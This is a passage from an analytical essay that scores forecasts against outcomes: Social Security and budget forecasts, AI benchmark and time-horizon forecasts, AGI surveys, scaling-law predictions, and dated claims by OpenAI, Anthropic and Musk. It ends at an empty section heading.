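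The second paper, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, tries to explain the change through interviews with people involved in forecasting and policy. Around 2000, politicians began pushing harder to change Social Security, and some tried to influence the forecasts. Kashin, King and Soneji concluded that the actuaries "hunkered down" to protect their independence. The actuaries relied heavily on their own judgement rather than formal statistical models, and in shutting out political demands they also missed evidence that retirees were living longer than expected.

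A small error of this kind can be expensive. Suppose the actuaries expect people to live for 20 years after they start drawing a pension, but people live for 20 and a half. Spending on each pensioner will then be about 2.5 percent higher than projected. If the actuaries dismiss the new data because it comes from people who want to cut benefits, the error will keep growing as people live longer.

The actuaries disputed the findings, and several facts support their position. They do not set the assumptions alone, since the programme's trustees, who include three cabinet secretaries, are formally responsible for them and outside panels of experts review them. The recession of 2007 to 2009 also reduced payroll taxes, so even an unbiased forecaster would have been too optimistic about the trust funds in the years before it. Many overlapping projections covered that recession, so the errors after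 2000 are far from independent.

Later data also support the actuaries. In 2012 Soneji and King forecast mortality with a statistical model that included smoking and obesity, and projected that by 2031 the trust funds would hold $730 billion less than the SSA expected. But American life expectancy at birth hardly rose between 2010 and 2019, then fell sharply in the pandemic. In 2012 the trustees projected that the combined trust funds would run out in 2033, and in 2025 they projected 2034. A large and growing optimistic bias should have moved that date much earlier.

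The interviews are the strongest evidence that resistance to pressure played a part, because the pattern of errors also fits other explanations. The UN was slow to accept that the baby boom had ended, and the OBR was slow to accept weak productivity growth, but political pressure isn't needed to explain either case. Kashin, King and Soneji make a stronger case for their remedies, which are formal statistical methods where possible, structured procedures where forecasters must use judgement, and enough published data and code for outsiders to reproduce the results. If outsiders can run the model, actuaries can test a hostile critic's evidence without having to trust the critic.

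### Whether independence reduces bias and error

Many governments have tried to protect budget forecasts from politics by having an independent public body, called a fiscal council, produce or check them. CBO and the OBR are examples. Since 2013, euro countries have had to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed.

Chile is Frankel's main example of success. In 2000 it created budget institutions in which independent panels of experts estimate long-run trends, and the government uses those estimates to judge how much of a deficit is temporary. Frankel found no optimistic bias in Chile's official forecasts, even in booms, and the government ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007. But this is weak evidence because it comes from one country. Chile's growth forecasts one year ahead were 0.8 percentage points too low on average, and an unexpected rise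 in the price of copper, its main export, may have made its forecasters look more cautious than they were.

Evidence from more countries supports the same conclusion. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma et al., 2019) examined the budget plans that EU governments submit each year. Countries with a fiscal council made less optimistic and more accurate forecasts, and complied better with budget rules. The councils may not have caused the improvement, because a government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council. Many councils also started after the financial crisis, when a recovery made optimistic forecasts less likely to fail.

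Even if councils remove bias completely, the gain in accuracy may be modest. Suppose a government's three-year budget forecasts are too favourable by 1.5 percent of GDP on average, as in Frankel's data, and the errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The root mean square error is √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.4 percent. Removing the bias would reduce it to 3 percent, an improvement of about a tenth. The benefit for policy is larger, because a bias in the same direction every year adds to debt, while scattered errors partly cancel out.

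The records of individual agencies fit this calculation. CBO's economic forecasts have been less optimistic about growth than the administration's, but only slightly more accurate. Despite their independence, the OBR expected a recovery in productivity for most of a decade, and CBO overestimated interest rates. Independent forecasters have less reason to want a particular answer, but they use the same data as everyone else and can be just as slow to abandon an old assumption.

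## The record of AI capability forecasts

Researchers began regularly scoring forecasts of AI capabilities only in the past decade, and most of the forecasts with known outcomes looked no more than four years ahead. They came from academics, independent research groups and superforecasters, people who did extremely well in earlier forecasting contests.

### What the forecasts are about

The easiest AI forecasts to check are those that predict a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) by a given date. But a benchmark stops being informative once systems answer nearly every question correctly, and a system that scores well may not do as well at ordinary work.

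An AI system's task time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Evaluators can measure it only roughly, because they must first estimate how long the tasks take people.

Forecasts of a named achievement, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, are easier to judge than more loosely worded ones. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. To judge that forecast, someone has to decide how much help counts.

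Forecasts of "human-level AI" are the hardest to check, because people disagree about what it means. One solution is to forecast a person's judgement instead. Participants in a 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The question will have a clear answer, but it will partly depend on Bostrom's standards.

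### Forecasting tournaments from 2019 to 2022

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks on the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 21 percent by mid-2023, 31 percent by 2024 and 52 percent by 2025. Steinhardt found this pace astonishingly fast, but the best system reached 50.3 percent by June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

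Steinhardt concluded in a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, that progress on the MATH benchmark had been much faster than predicted. Progress also beat the forecasts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, but was slower than expected on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

Researchers had tested only two older language models on MATH, so the forecasters had few results to extrapolate from. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. However, one participant wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that he was 90 percent confident the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without that limit.

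Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. He and the forecasting platform Metaculus did best among the groups he compared, and he judged both well calibrated. It is encouraging that both outcomes fell near the middle of his forecasts, but they would also have done so if his ranges had been far too wide.

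In 2019, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. Open Philanthropy's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers the 69 of 111 questions that had answers when it was written. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications. About 70 percent of the final predictions were better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

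The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 questions had outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these probabilities for what actually happened on four AI questions:

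| Outcome | Superforecasters (percent) | Domain experts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The four outcomes are not independent, because better language models produced all of them. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four happening could not exceed the chance of the least likely one. The superforecasters' probabilities therefore implied at most a 2.3 percent chance of all four, which is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters were badly calibrated on AI. The limit for the experts is 8.6 percent, which is weaker evidence of poor calibration.

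The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups did no better than two naive benchmarks, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend benchmark.

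### The expert panel since 2025

The institute now surveys a standing panel of more than 330 AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best systems reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also forecast 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53 percent at the end of 2025.

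Todd blames two mistakes: giving too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024, and thinking in percentage points. If a system's odds of answering a question correctly double every few months, its score rises from 2 percent to about 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57 and 72 percent. A forecaster who sees the first step and adds 2 points each time will expect only 16 percent at the end. Assuming flat growth in solar power is a similar mistake.

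The panel did better on some economic questions. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

Some benchmark forecasts have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a separate survey, whose median forecasts were about right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close for two other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low, apparently because some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend. Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore too broad, although the largest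 errors support it.

The panel's survey of April and May 2026 also covered AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

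On the panel's figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent (half of 80 percent), not 50 percent. It would reach 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys about human-level AI go back further, and their median dates have moved a great deal. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050. The research group AI Impacts then began a series of larger surveys, which asked researchers who had published at major conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

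A 13-year shift in one year suggests poor calibration, even though nobody yet knows the true date. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not expect to revise in a particular direction, because any expected change would already be in the forecast. The size of the revisions is also limited, because on average the squares of all the revisions to the expected date add up to the variance of the original forecast.

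Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected human-level AI in 2060, with a standard deviation of 30 years, and expected to learn about the date at an even rate until then. The variance of 900 would be spread over 38 years, so a typical yearly revision would be √(900 / 38), or about 5 years. A 13-year revision would be more than two and a half times as large.

Two things weaken this inference. Important news can arrive all at once, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also had about four times as many participants, from six conferences and journals instead of two, so some of the shift may be due to the change in respondents.

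A change of wording within the 2023 survey gives better evidence of poor calibration. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, instead of every task. Their median date was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the two answers cannot both be sensible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, also warns that optimists about AI may be more likely to enter the field and to answer surveys.

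The published medians also depend on statistical choices. Each researcher gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts must fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A shift of a few years between surveys can therefore mean very little.

The surveys' shorter-range forecasts have a mixed record. Researchers in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but they expected too much progress in robotics and game-playing and too little in language. In 2022, researchers thought AI was years away from doing several writing tasks that it could do within months. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one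 in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

### Predictions that came too soon

The best-known early predictions, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within 20 years, which was wrong by decades.

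Forecasts of self-driving cars were also too optimistic. In the mid-2010s, many journalists, engineers and carmakers expected fully driverless cars to be common by about 2020. By the end of that year, the public could hail one only in a small area around Phoenix, Arizona. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five predictions and counts four as misses, including Hinton's. Company leaders made most of the others.

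These examples show that AI forecasts can greatly overestimate the speed of progress, but they don't show how often this happens. People remember bold failures, and the ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions. Tournament results are less prone to this selection bias because organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

### METR's task time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure progress on a scale that does not stop at 100 percent. It gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which in simplified form is:

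chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / H)ᵇ]

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If *H* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the system succeeds on 80 percent of three-hour tasks, so its 80 percent time horizon is three hours. Both horizons refer to the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI system takes.

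To extrapolate, a forecaster assumes a constant doubling time *D*:

time horizon after m months = current time horizon × 2^(m/D)

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 50 percent time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which fits the faster recent trend better than the whole period. The choice of doubling time matters even over one year. The longest measured horizon was about 5 hours in late 2025. Thirteen months later, it would be about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 48 hours if it doubled every four.

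Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She soon thought this looked too low, because a model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95 percent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. That range included even the 6 or 7 hours implied by the earlier trend of doubling every seven months.

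The expert panel's forecasts of the 80 percent horizon fell behind faster. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. At either doubling time, the horizon would grow from the May result to eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he considered that on track.

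Extrapolating the trend has therefore worked better than most expert judgement so far, at least on METR's own tasks. Its main weaknesses are how the trend is measured and what the tasks represent.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested METR's time horizon measurements. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error in human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every test, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. Such an error would still shift forecast dates, by about five to eight months for a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings). If METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

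A larger doubt is whether METR's horizon applies to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with figures OpenAI and Google reported for their internal research tasks. At 80 percent success, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay any forecast of real-world ability by 20 months to three years. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly, so the delay could lengthen. The comparison is inexact because Naam infers the horizons on METR's scale from a general index of benchmark scores, but an error in that conversion is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

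METR's latest work gives some support to this criticism. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. AI systems continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

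### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at great speed. The scenario described the authors' most likely single path, not their median. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, has stated his median dates often enough to show how they moved:

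| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The first three dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the two for an automated coder come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI system that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. The superhuman AI researcher is a higher bar, so the later rows understate how far the forecasts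 have shortened.

The group had also begun to rely less on METR's time horizon for forecasting. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The November revision was the sharpest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* attributes the revision mainly to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its AI. METR put progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI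 caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, which matches 2^0.8. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4 percent chance.

They then tried a simple extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good experiments, which gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated pointed to late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

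The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either would affect every method that uses it. The 80 percent share is a guess, and the plausible range for total progress implies a speedup from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Outsiders also cannot check much of the underlying evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

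Still, the scenario behind these forecasts has held up well so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The November forecasts conflict sharply with the expert panel's, whose median expert gave only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. What happens by the end of 2027 will be strong evidence about which group understands AI progress better.

### Which forecasts were too slow

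Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores, task time horizons and achievements in mathematics have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts that machines would replace people throughout an occupation, such as radiology or driving, have tended to be too early. A plausible explanation is that a system can win a medal by solving set problems under controlled conditions, but replacing a worker also requires reliability, permission and often hardware. Forecasts of computing power and publications also predicted faster growth than occurred. It is too early to score the recent forecasts of human-level AI.

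The evidence for this pattern is thin. The main tournaments all cover the years since 2019, when companies greatly increased the size of language models, and some use the same benchmarks. Steinhardt's forecasters and those in the 2022 tournament, for instance, both underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. An analyst should therefore treat the record as one or two independent tests. Even forecasters with no lasting bias would underestimate progress in a single test about half the time.

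## Forecasts by AI companies

Outside forecasters rely mostly on published results. AI companies can also test models they haven't released, but they gain or lose money depending on what others expect of AI. Their statements about the future fall into four kinds:

- A technical prediction estimates a measured result of one training run before the run ends.
- A capability forecast is an expectation that AI will be able to do something by a stated date.
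- An internal target is a goal that a company sets for itself.
- A promotional claim makes a product or company look impressive, usually without a date or a test.

News reports often confuse companies' goals with forecasts. In October 2025 OpenAI announced two goals for automating its own research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information called the same announcement a "very specific prediction". A company can sensibly set a goal it has only a 30 percent chance of reaching, because the goal directs people's effort, and missing it would not show that the company forecasts badly.

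Promotional claims are even harder to score. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the psychologist and AI critic Marcus (2026) recalls Altman claiming in August 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. To check that claim, people would first have to agree on a list of tasks.

### Predicting the loss of a large model

Technical predictions have the best record. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The training loss measures the model's error as the average of −log(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

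A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers use more compute, or computing power, for training. The version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.054

Here *C* is the compute and C₀ is a constant. With that exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 12 percent. In a survey of later work in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fitted this type of formula found an exponent of about 0.05.

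The formula cannot hold forever, because it implies that the loss eventually approaches zero, and nobody can predict every word of a text. For its GPT-4 model, OpenAI therefore added a floor, *c*:

loss = a × Cᵇ + c

The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. Suppose three small training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.000, 2.416 and 2.002. The loss falls by 0.58 and then by 0.41, about 71 percent as much. If each later fall is also 71 percent of the previous one, the next four are 0.29, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.10. A model with 10,000 times the compute of the third run would then have a loss of about 1.25, and no amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.0. A formula without a floor, fitted to the last two runs, would predict 0.94, which is below that limit.

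OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of this kind. OpenAI fitted the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code excluded from the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate. The 2026 survey still uses GPT-4 as its example of a company accurately predicting a large model's results from small ones.

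Such predictions depend on choices that do not appear in the formula. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted curve varies with the range of compute and the training runs that researchers include. The 2020 paper also found that its formulas for compute and for data contradict each other at scales far beyond the models it tested. Its predictions had to fail before reaching that scale, but small changes in the exponents changed the scale greatly.

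### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using a test called HumanEval. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

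The method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI could therefore predict how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that smaller models sometimes solved, but not which new kinds of problems it would be able to solve.

Loss is easier to predict because it is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so it changes smoothly. A useful task often requires many correct steps in a row, so steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden jump in the ability to do the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it completes the task 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent, 36 percent, and at 99 percent, 82 percent.

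*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that real models began to improve on some tasks only once their loss had fallen below a certain level. Trends can even reverse. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did much better.

A scaling law gives a model's loss for a certain amount of compute, but not when a company will buy that compute or what users will then manage to do with the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said of AI models, "You don't truly know what they're capable of until they're deployed". A company's accurate predictions of loss are therefore little reason to trust its forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain year.

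### A scored list of dated statements

The table covers the best-known dated statements by three companies' leaders, with verdicts as of early December 2026.

| Statement | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024: AI will "probably" exceed all humans combined "in 5 years" | April 2029 | Open |
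| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Open, but the wording can hardly fail |
| Amodei, March 2025: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: in twelve months, AI "may" be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Not reached, but "may" allows for that |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
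| OpenAI, October 2025: a "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026: AI superhuman at "anything digital" by "the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Open |

### Anthropic and powerful AI

Anthropic stated the same forecast with three different levels of confidence within about a week in March 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House on 6 March that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic wrote in its web announcement of that submission that it expected such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". On 10 March, Amodei gave a timeline of two to four years in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent".

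If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the announcement will have been wrong, Amodei's spoken forecast will have been right, and the submission will have been neither right nor wrong. The spoken forecast is the most useful of the three because it includes both a period and a probability.

Anthropic defined powerful AI as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses any digital interface that a person can, works alone for hours, days or weeks, and controls laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. AI may already meet parts of this definition, especially in mathematics. But Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude still lagged well behind people in choosing which goals to pursue. A verdict in 2027 will depend on who judges "most disciplines" and whether one system must have every property.

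### The share of code that AI writes

Amodei's prediction about code has the shortest horizon and the most data, but he didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took it to mean all code, and after six months asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it, which gave it an F. DX, which surveys developers at more than 500 organisations, found that they attributed only about 30 percent of their merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase) to AI in early 2026. Developers may misjudge the share, but not by enough to make the prediction correct if it meant all code.

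The most charitable reading of Amodei's prediction covers only code at Anthropic. About seven months after the prediction, an AI safety researcher estimated in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote around 50 percent of the company's merged code, and near 90 percent on some teams. Counting scripts that people run once and discard would bring the total closer to 90 percent, but few listeners would have understood Amodei to include them.

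Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code. If that share was 3 percent, a forecast of no change would have missed the later estimate of 50 percent by 47 points, while Amodei's forecast of 90 percent missed it by 40. He correctly predicted a very large change but expected it too soon. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code, so the share may have reached 90 percent about a year late or not at all.

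Redwood Research also scored the prediction as a probability. If Amodei's median was about four and a half months, he was implying a roughly 65 percent chance that it would come true within six months and a 35 percent chance that it wouldn't. The researcher, who had expected it to fail, claimed to have beaten him by slightly more than one bit. A one-bit lead means having given twice the probability to what happened, so the researcher was claiming to have put the chance of failure at just over 70 percent. That is a small lead, and a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration.

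Amodei's description of the outcome is more worrying than the missed prediction. In autumn 2025 he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then limited the claim to "many teams". In January 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny, put the company's figure at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the company's more careful figure for May. At about the same time, Amodei gave a new date, predicting that AI might do most software engineering work within six to twelve months.

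Some observers judge the prediction more favorably. A year after it was made, the technology blog Daring Fireball suggested in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90 percent or more of all new lines of code. The blog offered no measurement, but the suggestion is plausible if it includes the large amounts of code that people generate and never merge.

### OpenAI's research intern

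OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its first target, an AI research intern, on time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every workday of human labour in its research organisation.

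That figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. OpenAI's figures on success are less impressive. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over six months needed at least one human intervention. An intern also needs help, so this is compatible with the claim. But OpenAI gave the definition in the same post that declared success, and it did the measuring itself. OpenAI met the target on a modest definition, which is little evidence of whether it can meet the next one. The automated researcher due by March 2028 would set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026), and planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did in August.

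### Musk's moving dates

Musk's 2024 prediction for the end of 2025 was wrong on any ordinary reading. By then, AI systems could recall more facts than any person, but the best ones completed only about half of software tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

In April 2024, Musk's longer-range forecast was that AI would surpass all humans combined in five years. In July 2026 he again said about five years, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). The predicted date therefore moved from 2029 to about 2031, roughly one year for each year that passed. A forecaster who had learned nothing about how far AI still had to go would produce the same pattern.

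Marcus argues that Musk did the same by quietly changing his prediction for the end of 2025 to 2027. That is only partly fair, because the 2027 prediction leaves out physical work but requires AI to be superhuman at everything digital, a higher standard than being smarter than any one person. It is also easier to refute, since a single digital task that people still do better would be enough.

### What companies gain from bold or cautious forecasts

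Forecasting early dates helps a company attract investors, staff and customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), three American companies, including Anthropic, seemed likely in June 2026 to list their shares that year at valuations above $1 trillion, which no company had done on an American exchange. Anthropic listed in November.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his analysis of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI. He puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue at that rate and make sense only if the business keeps growing very fast. Investors who doubted the company's forecasts would have little reason to buy its shares.

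The same commitments are also evidence that the companies' forecasts are sincere, because a company that privately expected progress to stall would be reckless to sign them. Executives may exaggerate for financial reasons, but they probably do believe that powerful AI is near.

Forecasting an early date can also help a company argue for the policies it wants. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic used its forecast to argue for government testing of AI models and tighter controls on chip exports. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and for much wider use of AI by federal agencies. A later date would have weakened the case for all of these requests, including those that benefit the public more than the company.

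Liability and regulation, however, give companies reasons to be cautious in their claims. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering, so companies disclose a wide range of risks. In its filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Claims that a model is highly capable can also attract regulators' attention. The Center for American Progress traces the Trump administration's 2026 framework for the most capable models to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos model posed serious cybersecurity risks.

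These pressures affect different statements, so they don't cancel out. A warning about extinction protects a company from lawsuits without pushing its forecasts later, and it may convince investors that the technology is powerful. The fear of liability mostly affects formal documents, while executives give their boldest dates in interviews and on social media. A figure in a filing or a system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) therefore deserves more weight than one from a conference stage.

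Governments have a similar motive to bias their budget forecasts, but the errors eventually appear in official accounts. A company that forecasts its own progress often holds the only data that could prove the forecast wrong.

### What companies know that outsiders don't

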